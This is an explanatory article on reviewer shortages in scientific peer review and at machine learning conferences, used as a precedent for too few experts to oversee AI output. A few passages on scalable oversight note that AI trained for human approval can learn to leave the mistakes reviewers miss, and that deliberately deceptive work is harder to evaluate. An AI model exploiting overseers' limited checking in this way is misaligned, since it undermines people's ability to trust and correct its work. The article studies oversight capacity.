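# Reviewer shortages in scientific peer review as a precedent for a shortage of expert oversight of AI

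## How peer review works and why AI oversight is compared with it

In peer review, researchers assess a scientific paper submitted in their field, and an editor or conference chair uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. Most reviewers do this work unpaid, alongside their own research. Editors and conference organisers have complained for years that the number of papers grows faster than the number of people willing to review them. Several writers on artificial intelligence now treat that shortage as a precedent for a shortage of expert oversight of AI, in which qualified people check AI outputs or actions for training, evaluation or approval. AI systems produce work that needs such checking much faster than human authors produce papers.

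### Review at a journal and at a conference

A journal handles each paper on its own timetable. An editor first reads enough of the manuscript to decide whether it deserves full review. A rejection at this stage is called a desk rejection. If the paper goes forward, the editor asks researchers who know the subject to review it. Some decline and some never answer, so the editor may send many invitations to get a few reports. (The acceptance rate of invitations is the share that researchers agree to, not the share of papers that the journal accepts.) Usually, according to the software researcher Martin Monperrus, two or three volunteers assess the paper's "validity, novelty, and clarity". The editor reads their reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision, which often goes back to the same reviewers.

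Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where thousands of papers arrive by one deadline and all the decisions are due at the same time. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a deadline of January 28, 2026, for full papers. The timetable in ICML's instructions gave organisers two weeks to assign the papers, reviewers four weeks to write their reports, and authors and reviewers another two weeks to discuss them. Authors would learn the result on April 30. An area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers and recommends decisions, and at ICML a senior area chair oversees each area chair. If a report doesn't arrive, an area chair has to find a substitute within days, whereas a journal editor can wait or invite somebody else. For example, NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, set aside July 6 to 13, 2026, for emergency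 reviews.

Conferences of this size no longer rely on volunteers alone. They also use reciprocal reviewing, which requires people who submit papers to review others' papers. Under ICML's version, described by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, authors must nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, anyone who submits four or more papers must serve as a reviewer or organiser, and reviewers who neglect their duties may have all their own papers desk-rejected. In computational linguistics, ACL Rolling Review's *Incentives 2026* (2025) requires nearly every author to register as a reviewer or area chair, and NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* extends an earlier rule for reviewers to cover area chairs. A shortage at a journal therefore appears as refused invitations, whereas a conference can fill every slot by compulsion and still lack people able to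 judge the papers they receive.

### Whether a paper is right and whether it matters

Reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are correct and whether the paper is important. A paper can be entirely sound but modest in importance, or exciting but based on a broken proof. ICML asks its reviewers to score soundness and significance separately, each from one to four, and reminds them that "Soundness is distinct from impact". NeurIPS's guidelines also separate quality from significance.

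ICML describes verifying proofs and experiments as often the most time-consuming part of a review, and conferences do not expect reviewers to check everything. NeurIPS tells reviewers of theoretical papers that they are "not expected to verify every line". On ICML's confidence scale, reviewers can be "fairly confident" in an assessment while stating that they did not carefully check the mathematics. OpenAIReview's *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* says that thorough review of every detail is impossible in the time human reviewers have. Even a well-staffed conference therefore certifies only that a few experts examined a paper and found no disqualifying fault. Similarly, when two reviewers agree that a paper is important, their agreement does not show that either would notice a mistake in it.

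### Where AI developers use expert judgment

A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write and answer questions, learns part of its behaviour from human ratings. People compare answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, recalled in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough for people to label every episode by hand. Non-specialists can rate a summary or a letter, but rating a proof or a laboratory protocol takes someone from the field. Specialists are also needed to evaluate AI output when no answer key exists. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family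 journals, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

Developers also need people to approve the work of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a program or running an experiment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended. They write that at a late stage of automation, the humans' role would be "analogous to a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant". The law adds to this demand. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act presumes that people can scrutinise what they approve in high-risk uses, however much there is to approve.

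Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. Developers might split a hard question into parts that a person can judge, or have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Yondon Fu stresses in *Supervising unreliable experts* that the systems know more than their supervisors in many domains. Peer review is a closer precedent for the problem of volume than for the problem of difficulty, because a reviewer is by definition the author's peer. Having enough reviewers for every paper would not help a field assess an argument that no human can evaluate.

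### The capacity condition

The volume problem comes down to one inequality:

submissions × reviews per paper ≤ reviewers × papers each will review

A hypothetical conference receives 10,000 submissions and needs four reviews of each, or 40,000 in total. Its 8,000 reviewers can supply exactly that many if they take five papers each. The next year, submissions rise by 30% to 13,000, while the organisers recruit 10% more reviewers. The conference now needs 52,000 reviews and can expect 44,000. Each row of the table shows a way to close the gap of 8,000 reviews by changing a single number.

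| Remedy | With the gap | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 8,800 people | 10,400 people |
| Heavier loads | 5 papers each | just under 6 papers each |
| Fewer reviews per paper | 4 for every paper | 3 for 8,000 papers, 4 for the other 5,000 |
| Fewer papers admitted to review | 13,000 papers | 11,000 papers |

Each remedy has a drawback. The extra 1,600 reviewers will probably have less experience, since organisers tend to ask experienced people first. Reviewers with heavier loads have less time for each paper. With one fewer report per paper, a decision depends more on which reviewers the paper happened to get. Rejecting 2,000 papers without review requires either a quick judgment of their quality or a rule such as a limit on submissions per author.

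The inequality treats all reports alike, so it does not show when reviewers cover a shortage by spending less time on each report. Suppose a careful report takes four hours and each of the 8,800 reviewers has twenty hours to give. Together they can write 44,000 careful reports, or all 52,000 if they spend a little under three and a half hours on each. A count of completed reviews would not reveal the difference. Naito avoids this problem by measuring hours. The number of outputs, multiplied by the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, must not exceed the reviewer time available. If the time needed is greater, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and in both cases reviewers find a smaller share of the errors.

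Institutions may be slow to notice that overload is making review worse. If one paper in ten contains a serious error and reviewers catch half of these, they catch 500 and miss 500 among 10,000 papers. If submissions then rise to 13,000 and overload cuts the detection rate to 40%, reviewers catch 520 and miss 780. The organisers see only the errors that reviewers catch, so review seems to them to have improved slightly.

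Naito also shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load always overtakes capacity eventually. With load growing at 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years, whereas halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. Naito presents the model as uncalibrated, and its result depends on the assumption that capacity grows by a fixed amount. If reviewing time compounded as fast as the load, the overload would never come. Reciprocal reviewing is an attempt to make reviewing time keep up in this way. If every paper supplied a different reviewer, and each reviewer took as many papers as a paper needs reports, there would be enough reviews for any number of papers, though the reviewers would not necessarily be competent. AI oversight differs from peer review in several ways,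 one of which is that an AI agent does not supply a human reviewer along with its output.

### Who draws the comparison

Naito treats peer review, patent examination, court filings and the human checking of AI output as a single problem. The argument applies to any domain where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can settle correctness, a person or organisation is accountable for what is accepted, and anybody may submit. Some AI oversight doesn't meet these conditions. For example, a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis controls its own caseload, so hiring and better tools may keep up with the checking.

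Monperrus is less careful about scope, applying one rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", to both code review and scientific papers. He concludes that AI should do the checking as well as the writing. Naito replies that an unreliable verifier must itself be verified, and that where a person carries the responsibility, the chain ends with a human who has limited hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) starts from the researcher who runs many agents at once: "If an author cannot keep up with their own output, the community cannot either". It proposes auditing samples of individual claims, with published error rates, instead of reading everything.

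Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from peer review itself. They describe the problem at machine learning conferences as "scaling human expertise linearly with an exponentially growing workload", and they recommend peer review as a test-bed for AI because it combines fact-checking, argument and judgments of value. Fu lists peer review among the older methods organisations use to supervise experts who know more than their managers but still make mistakes. The essay *can we safely automate alignment research* also raises the problem of supply, describing humans as "slow, and scarce", but does not rely on peer review to make the point.

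Leike drew the opposite lesson from peer review, that people may be able to supervise research they could not have produced in the time they spend checking it. He estimated that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, at four reviews of three hours each. Even with so little checking, separate committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%. The 77% also measures agreement about admission to a conference, not about truth, and Leike limited his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets in. He also allowed that work constructed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate.

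### The precedent as five claims

The warning drawn from peer review combines five claims. Any one of them could be true even if the others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Willing experts lag behind output.** Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, report exponential growth in submissions to AI conferences and a pool of good reviewers that "has grown much more slowly". *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) extends the point to science in general and expects generative AI to widen the gap. Records of invitations and submissions can test this, provided they separate people who are willing and qualified from the much larger number who have merely published something.

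2. **Less experienced people fill the gap.** Organisers who must find a reviewer for every paper can lower their requirements. Data on reviewers' careers would show whether they do. Whether reviews get worse as a result is a matter for experiments, since a doctoral student with a free week may read more closely than a professor with an hour.

3. **Overloaded checkers take shortcuts or delegate to machines.** Naito expects reviewers under overload to decide in batches, or to go by an author's affiliation and reputation, while the institution reports the same throughput as ever. The evidence he cites comes from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application searched less, granted more patents and granted less valid ones. *Managing Verification Debt* describes delegation: authors pass unchecked AI-assisted work to reviewers, who turn to AI for their assessments,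 and agreement between models then takes the place of independent checking.

4. **Producers adapt to weak checking.** *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) gives a formal version, in which the cost of producing research helps an editor to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and cheap AI output lets the weak imitate the strong. Agarwal and colleagues already object to "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers that vary one theme. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) adds that safeguards can move errors and labour elsewhere without removing them. In AI training the adaptation requires no intent: Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimising for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

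5. **Failures surface late and in bulk.** In 2020, as Naito recounts, a paper based on unverifiable data led the World Health Organization to pause part of a major trial of hydroxychloroquine before the retraction came. That was one paper. Bowkis and colleagues fear something wider from AI agents, which share training data and internal parameters and so may repeat one mistake across many results. Later experiments usually expose errors in science, but a mistaken judgment that an AI system is safe could lead to its deployment before anybody finds the error. This part of the claim is a forecast, and the history of peer review can show only whether errors have accumulated in this way among human authors.

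## What journal records show about review invitations

Journals manage submissions with software that logs every request to review, the reply, and the date any report arrives. The logs are relevant to the first of the five claims, that the number of willing experts is not keeping up with output, because they show how many people an editor must ask before someone agrees. They do not record how good the report was, or whether a person who declined was qualified to write one.

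### ScholarOne journals from 2018 to 2025

The largest set of logs comes from ScholarOne, a submission system that handles about one in four scholarly articles worldwide. Silverchair, which sells ScholarOne to publishers, analyses the logs itself. According to Silverchair (2026), editors needed an average of 2.3 invitations to secure one review in 2018 and now need 4.5. The reviewer pool grew by 54% over the same period. The number of invitations more than doubled, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%, according to *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by the American standards body NISO.

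NISO dates the 22% acceptance rate to 2024, but it probably belongs to 2025. Silverchair's release and *Future of peer review*, by the nursing editor Cynthia Saver, both say that the rate fell by nearly half between 2018 and 2025. The fall was smaller by 2024, when a reader commenting on Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, put the decline in researchers' availability at almost one-third, which would leave an acceptance rate near 29%. The 22% also matches the current figure of 4.5 invitations needed to secure a review, since one divided by 4.5 is about 22%. This suggests that Silverchair counts a review as secured once somebody agrees to write it. Some who agree never deliver, so each finished report probably takes more than 4.5 invitations.

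To see the combined effect of these changes, suppose that a pool of 100 people received 100 invitations in 2018 and that Silverchair's rates of change applied.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 100 | 154 |
| Invitations | 100 | 200 |
| Acceptance rate of invitations | 43% | 22% |
| Agreed reviews | 43 | 44 |
| Invitations per person | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Agreed reviews per person | 0.43 | 0.29 |

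Editors sent twice as many invitations, but reviewers accepted about the same number. The average person in the reviewer pool received 30% more invitations and agreed to a third fewer reviews.

This calculation assumes that invitations exactly doubled, that every figure covers the same years and journals, and that ScholarOne counted its pool in the same way throughout. Invitations rose by "over 100%". If they rose by 120%, agreements rose by about an eighth and agreements per person fell by 27%. Total reviewing probably did grow. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025), with data from 2018 to 2024, shows reviewing up by 60% to 93% in South Asia, Southeast Asia, East Asia and North Africa, and down by less than 6% in North America, South America and Western Europe. The definition of the pool could matter more, because if it includes everyone with an account, people who registered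 to submit a single paper would pull down the average even if active reviewers reviewed as much as before.

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of reviews. Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, reports that year-on-year growth in submissions rose from 17% in 2025 to 33% in the first quarter of 2026. The pool grew by 54% over seven years, or about 6% a year. Editors have coped partly by sending a smaller share of papers to reviewers. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections rose by 72% while all decisions on submissions rose by 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for each acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, so the number of accepted papers grew by only about 17%.

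Dahl treats desk rejections as a rough proxy for the quality of submissions. He also notes that growth in early 2026 was fastest at the smallest journals, at 81% for those with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter compared with 20% for those with more than 1,500. This pattern is consistent with authors sending AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, but it may also reflect researchers in expanding fields finding new outlets. The counts also do not show how often editors desk-rejected reasonable papers because nobody would review them.

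Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors also spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never reply. It is less clear whether papers as a whole now take longer. Saver, citing the 2026 report, says the median time from submission to acceptance rose by 23 days between 2018 and 2025. In the 2025 report, however, publishing times fell by 6 to 19 days in five fields, with the largest one-year drop in 2024. Either times rose sharply in 2025 or the two reports measured different things.

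### Earlier and smaller sets of logs

Publons' *Global State of Peer Review* (2018) takes the series back to 2013. Publons, a website where researchers log their reviews, combined its own data with ScholarOne's logs and a survey of more than 11,800 researchers. Because it used ScholarOne's logs, its figures are not an independent check on Silverchair's. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2018), reviewers accepted about 54% of invitations in 2013 and 44% in 2017, while the number of invitations grew by 9.8% a year. Over the four years, those rates imply 45% more invitations and 18% more agreements to review. Submissions grew by 6.1% a year, or 27% in total. So agreements were still rising before 2018, but already more slowly than submissions.

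Barros, writing about the Publons report for an Australian newsletter, gave a figure of 2.4 invitations per completed review at the end of 2017 and projected 3.6 by 2025 if the trend continued. Silverchair's figure of 4.5 is well above that projection, even though it seems to leave out reviewers who agreed and then didn't submit a review.

The editors of PRiMER, a journal of medical education research, analyzed its ScholarOne data on 2,951 invitations to review 459 manuscripts between January 2017 and July 2025 (Morley, Prunuske and colleagues, 2025, *Reviewer Engagement Trends at a Journal*). Researchers accepted 45% of invitations in 2017, 56% in 2020, 36% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The completion rate for promised reviews fell from 89% in 2021 to 76% in 2025. Together, the 2025 rates mean that 29% of invitations led to a report.

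Morley and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for differences between individual reviewers. They estimated that the odds of accepting an invitation fell by about a third each year, much faster than the journal's overall rates did. This could happen if people agreed to early requests and refused later ones while the editors kept finding new reviewers, but they did not examine causes. The study covers only one journal, with about 340 invitations a year.

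Logs from six journals in ecology and evolution, covering 2003 to 2015, allow a more direct test of reviewer fatigue, the idea that people decline because editors ask them too often. At four of the journals, the share of invitations that produced a review fell from 56% to 37%, mainly because a larger share of the people who replied declined. It did not fall at the other two. The number of invitations per person did not rise consistently over the 13 years, because editors met the growing demand by inviting new people. Most people invited by a given journal received only one invitation from it in a year.

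Fatigue does seem to affect individuals. People who received one invitation from a journal in a year agreed 56% of the time, against 40% for people who received six. But very few people received six, and the decline in agreement rates over the years was about as steep among those who received only one, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause at these journals. Researchers may have had less time because of administration and grant applications, or may have become less willing to work unpaid for commercial publishers. They may also have been answering requests from other journals, which would not appear in these logs.

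### Too few experts or badly distributed requests

The decline in acceptance of review invitations is well documented, but people disagree about what it means. Some think research now produces more papers than its experts can review. Others think there are plenty of experts, but editors keep asking the same people or the wrong ones.

The main argument for the second view is a model from *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, in which Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016) estimated how many reviews biomedicine needed in 2015 and how many its researchers could supply. They started from 1.1 million articles in the MEDLINE database, then allowed for papers that were never published, resubmissions after rejection and second rounds of review. They assumed that editors rejected a quarter of submissions without review and used an average of 2.5 reviewers per round.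 The total was about 9.0 million reviews by 1.8 million people, or five each.

To estimate supply, Kovanis and colleagues counted authors and assumed that each could do as many reviews as active reviewers do. In 2015, 6.4 million people published an article, 249% more than the number of reviewers needed. Counting only that year's first and last authors, who usually did or directed the work, left 2.1 million, a surplus of 15%. This surplus shrank to 5% or less when the model used Publons data from earlier years. It became a large deficit when the model used the reviewing pattern of one journal, *Nature Materials*, though Kovanis and colleagues call that case extreme. A more important limitation is that the model counts every author as available. It shows that biomedicine has enough researchers to do the reviewing, but some will be unwilling, and many of the willing will know little about the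 subject of a given paper.

The same study found that a fifth of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. If the reviews had been split equally, each researcher would have done between 1.4 and 4.2 a year. Among those who reviewed, 5% spent at least 13% of their research time on it, while 70% spent 1% or less. *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities* (Petchey, Fox and Haddon, 2014) compared the number of reviews that researchers wrote for four ecology journals with the number that their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, between 20% and 52% of researchers wrote less than half as many reviews as their submissions required, and between 12% and 44% wrote more than twice as many.

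Sharing the work more evenly would therefore help. How long it would help depends on whether the additional papers come from new authors, who can also review, or from the same authors writing more, which AI tools make easier. If the number of authors stayed fixed, a surplus of 15% would last a little over two years if the number of papers grew by 6.1% a year, the rate Publons reported, and about six months if it grew by 33% a year. A surplus of 249% would last 21 years at 6.1% growth and just over four years at 33%.

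The clearest evidence that editors overlook willing reviewers is geographic. Publons divided the 20 most productive countries and territories into established and emerging regions. Between 2013 and 2017, the nine emerging regions, including China, India and Iran, produced 29.3% of articles but only 18.9% of ScholarOne reviews. Unwillingness doesn't explain the gap, because researchers in emerging regions accepted invitations more often and finished reviews sooner, as Social Science Space (2018) noted. But most editors came from established regions and favoured reviewers from their own regions. NISO reports that researchers in East and Southeast Asia are still more likely to accept than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe.

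Inviting more reviewers from emerging regions might not raise acceptance of invitations as much as these comparisons suggest, because people who rarely receive requests may agree readily but become more selective once requests are frequent. Their reviews may also differ. According to UKSG's *2018 Global State of Peer Review*, reviews from emerging regions averaged 250 words, compared with 528 from established ones. But a short review can identify a fatal error that a long one misses, so length alone isn't enough to judge whether editors would get less useful reviews.

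When editors spread their requests more widely, reviewing can become more evenly shared, as it did in American political science. *Reviewing and the State of the Discipline* (Djupe and Walker, 2025) compares surveys of American political scientists from 2013 and 2024, each with about 600 completed responses. In 2013, white respondents received an average of ten requests a year and other respondents received six. By 2024, both groups received about eight. Full professors in doctoral programmes did about 2.5 fewer reviews a year in 2024 than in 2013, which brought them level with their junior colleagues at around six. The share of respondents who did half of all the reviewing rose from 13% to 18%.

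Acceptance rates fell as the work spread. In 2013 people who received many invitations accepted them as often as people who received few, but by 2024 they accepted them less often, and the rate fell most among assistant professors. More respondents in every group felt unqualified to review some of the papers they received. But about half of the assistant professors in doctoral programmes wanted to review more, as did about half of the faculty below full professor outside those programmes, which is hard to reconcile with general exhaustion. The surveys may overstate willingness to review, however, because fewer than a quarter of the people contacted finished them and the survey invitations mentioned peer review.

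Silverchair partly agrees that editors ask the wrong people. It says that publishers have a "targeting problem" as well as a motivation problem, and that editors rely most on the least effective ways of finding reviewers. Silverchair has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since its *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts* (2026) announces a tool that recommends reviewers to editors. Santhakumar (2026), a marketing manager at a publishing-services company, also argues in *Peer Review Capacity Starts With the Match* that better targeting may matter more than additional invitations.

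In Silverchair's data, finding reviewers through a personal relationship has a higher acceptance rate than using a database or search tool. According to Saver, when Silverchair asked reviewers why they accepted, 36% said they knew the editor, 26% said they cared about the topic, and 20% said they regularly read, published in or reviewed for the journal. The ecology and evolution logs fit this pattern loosely. Editors wrote to reviewers themselves at the two journals with no decline, while assistants did it for them at three of the four with a decline. But those two journals also published more work on evolution and genetics, so their communities may have been more willing to review.

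Personal requests make it harder to spread reviewing work evenly. Angela Cochran warned in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that an editor who picks 50 favourites from a list of 10,000 will burn them out. Editors can get a better response by asking people they know, but this makes it hard to lighten those people's load. Some of the surplus that Kovanis and colleagues found is therefore probably out of reach. Still, the evidence up to 2017 suggests that the problem is bad distribution rather than a lack of experts. This is much less certain for 2026, when submissions are growing several times faster than the reviewer pool.

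### Why people decline

An editor usually cannot tell whether someone who declines a review is an expert without time or lacks the expertise, and this difference matters for claims about a shortage of experts. At the *American Political Science Review*, the editor Marijke Breuning and the journal's staff examined the replies to 4,563 review requests sent in 2013. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, 25% of the people who declined said they were too busy without mentioning other reviews, 14% said they had too many other reviews to do, and 8% said they were not experts on the subject. Almost 29% gave no reason.

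If those answers are typical, most refusals come from people who knew enough to review the paper but lacked the time. But "too busy" is also a polite way to turn down a dull paper, and people who never replied gave no reason. The proportions may also have changed, since many more political scientists felt unqualified by 2024.

In 2026 some reviewers adopted a reason for declining that appears in none of these studies. Hullman and Siddiq's *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026) is a public pledge to refuse papers whose prose appears to be predominantly AI-generated. Reviewers normally assume that authors chose their claims deliberately and are prepared to defend them. Hullman and Siddiq argue that heavily AI-generated prose gives reviewers less reason to assume this, and that volunteers may keep their scarce judgment for papers where the authors' involvement is clearer.

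The pledge is narrower than a boycott of AI. Hullman and Siddiq acknowledge that AI-sounding prose is an imperfect sign of how much the authors contributed. They do not want journals to accept or reject a paper on that evidence alone, and they do not excuse reviewers who break confidentiality by uploading manuscripts to detection services. They see the pledge as a temporary measure to push journals to get better assurance of authors' accountability before sending papers to reviewers.

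The pledge came too late to explain the decline up to 2025. If many reviewers adopt it, the share of invitations accepted could fall further, even in fields that have enough experts and where editors know how to find them. Journals that still wanted reviews of the refused papers would have to ask people who are less selective about what they review, though not necessarily less expert. In most submission logs, these refusals would be counted with all the others, although the pledge includes a standard reply that reviewers can use to tell the editor why they declined.

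## Submission and reviewer counts at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences make many of their authors review, so few figures exist on how often people refuse. One exception is NeurIPS (2026), which invited 1,021 people to review workshop proposals, mostly from its lists of top reviewers in past years. It recruited 353 of them, or 35%, and the rest declined or did not answer. The rate at ScholarOne journals is lower, at 22%. For ordinary papers, the best evidence is the number of submissions and the number of reviewers the organisers find.

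### Counts from the organisers

The main track of NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew faster, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). Submissions to the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) grew more slowly, by 24% to 16,092, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

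ICML (2026) officially counts 24,661 submissions to its main track. Other figures have circulated, perhaps because during the review period ICML announced the number only on social media (Kamath, Gorman and Emerson, *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To*). The 2025 count was 12,107, according to an email from ICML quoted in a forum post, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* That count excludes desk-rejected papers. If the 2026 count includes them, submissions slightly less than doubled.

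The submission count for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, depends on the stage at which papers are counted. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) mentions more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, with 22,977 remaining after the organisers removed papers that broke the rules. The table uses the 22,495 papers that AAAI matched to 24,854 reviewers in the first phase of review, because both numbers describe the same step.

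| Conference | Submissions | Change on previous year | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | – | 20,518 | 1.05 | 13.0 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | – | 18,325 | 0.63 | 14.1 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | +68% | 21,674 | 0.90 | 11.9 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | about +100% | – | – | – |
| AAAI-26 | 22,495 | about +100% | 24,854 | 0.91 | – |
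| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | +24% | – | – | – |

The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, ICLR 2027 and AAAI-27 do not seem to have published submission counts yet.

These conferences have roughly one reviewer per paper, so if each paper needs four reviews, the average reviewer writes about four. That load is manageable but rising. At four reviews per paper, ICLR needed 2.5 from each reviewer in 2025 and 3.6 in 2026. The actual load in 2026 was higher because some listed reviewers apparently wrote nothing. ICLR listed 21,674 reviewers in its fact sheet but reported in its retrospective on the conference that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each.

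Some of this work led to no decision because authors withdrew 5,042 of the ICLR papers, probably most of them after seeing their reviews. The 76,139 reviews average about four per paper counting the withdrawn papers, and 5.5 without them.

ICLR reduced the load on area chairs by nearly doubling their number in a year, from 823 to 1,634. But the number of senior area chairs rose only from 71 to 79, so each oversaw about 21 area chairs instead of 12.

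Software engineering conferences have smaller committees and heavier reviewing loads, but they show the same trend. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee of the Automated Software Engineering conference grew from 148 to 326 members between 2020 and 2025, while the number of papers it reviewed rose from 408 to 1,136. At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 8.3 papers to 10.5. Machine learning conferences have kept individual loads at less than half of that by drafting thousands of authors as reviewers, which makes it harder to be selective about who reviews.

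### Growth before and after capable language models

The program chairs of ICLR wrote in a forum post that much of the growth in machine learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantively to it. The ICML counts in the same post partly support this. ICML received 5,513 submissions in 2021, 5,630 in 2022, 6,538 in 2023 and 9,473 in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months before the ICML 2023 deadline, so it can explain little of the growth through 2023. Submissions rose by 45% in 2024, when LLMs could polish a paper's prose but do little of the research. NeurIPS submissions grew by an average of 18% a year between 2020 and 2025.

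The doubling at ICML in 2026 came after AI systems became much more capable. ICLR's chairs say such systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot understand or verify the main claims. They add that established researchers, who face a more competitive job market, also feel pressure to produce more papers with these tools.

AI is probably responsible for a large part of the recent increase, but the counts can't show how large. Researchers in computer vision had access to the same tools, yet CVPR grew by only 24%. The counts also include some papers more than once, since authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. NeurIPS rejected about 16,300 papers in 2025, many of which could have reappeared at ICLR or ICML within months. As Su and Su point out, unreliable review scores may encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of a lucky result.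 If overload makes scores less reliable, it could therefore increase submissions even if nobody wrote more papers.

### ACL Rolling Review in May 2026

Computational linguistics researchers submit papers to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which runs several review cycles a year, and can then take a paper and its reviews to any participating conference. The May 2026 cycle received far more papers than the organisers had prepared for. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) gives the counts in the first three rows below. The last two rows follow from those counts, assuming each paper needs three reviews.

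| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +0.6% |
| Reviews per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

To keep workloads at the January level, the organisers would have needed about 3,400 more reviewers and 875 more area chairs. They gained one reviewer for every 3.3 additional papers, but only one area chair for every 730. Area chairs need more experience than reviewers, so requiring more authors to serve does less to increase the number of area chairs.

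Demand varies between cycles because conference deadlines do, and the organisers ask authors to use the quieter cycles. The change from January to May is therefore not a growth rate. A comparison with May 2025 would separate this seasonal effect from long-term growth. Reviewers still have to cope with the peaks, and there were too few reviewers in May.

The organisers learned of the shortage late. They can work out how many reviewers they have only after checking the authors' qualifications, which takes several days after the submission deadline. They then considered three options:

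- giving all qualified authors the same load
- lowering the qualification threshold for reviewers
- giving authors with several submissions more papers to review

They adopted the second and third, and acknowledged that this "may negatively affect the quality of the review process". They do not say how far they lowered the threshold, or whether the 10,636 reviewers include people who qualified only because it was lowered. If the count includes them, the shortage by January's standard was larger than the table suggests.

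Many authors were upset, especially those who had asked for a light load and then learned that the request applied only to voluntary reviewing. The organisers refused to reduce anyone's compulsory load because they could not find volunteers to take over the work. They let authors withdraw papers without the usual penalty and resubmit them in the next cycle, but this only postponed the reviewing.

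The organisers say the system received more "good-faith, properly formatted research papers" than it could handle, which they call a "luxury problem". They don't blame fraud or AI-generated text. If they are right, better detection of worthless papers would not have been enough. They also say they lowered their requirements to find enough reviewers, which is the most direct evidence so far that less experienced people fill the gap.

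### How conferences enlarged their reviewer pools

Other conferences have expanded their reviewer pools mainly by recruiting authors. AAAI expected every author of an AAAI-26 paper to join the pool, barring extenuating circumstances, and vetted them by research experience. In 2023, AAAI had 7,889 committee members, including area chairs. Jenkins and Taylor give more than 28,000 for 2026, which Verma says was three times as many as the year before, so at least two-thirds of them were not on the previous year's committee. AAAI limited its dependence on compulsory reviewers by assigning each paper only one of them, along with two other reviewers, in the first phase.

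ICLR's increase in area chairs similarly means that at least 811 of the 1,634 in 2026 did not have that role in 2025, though they may have had it earlier or at another conference. ICML requires its area chairs to have seniority, reviewing experience and broad knowledge of several areas of machine learning. For 2026, it closed self-nominations after an initial round of selection and kept a nomination form open in case it needed more people.

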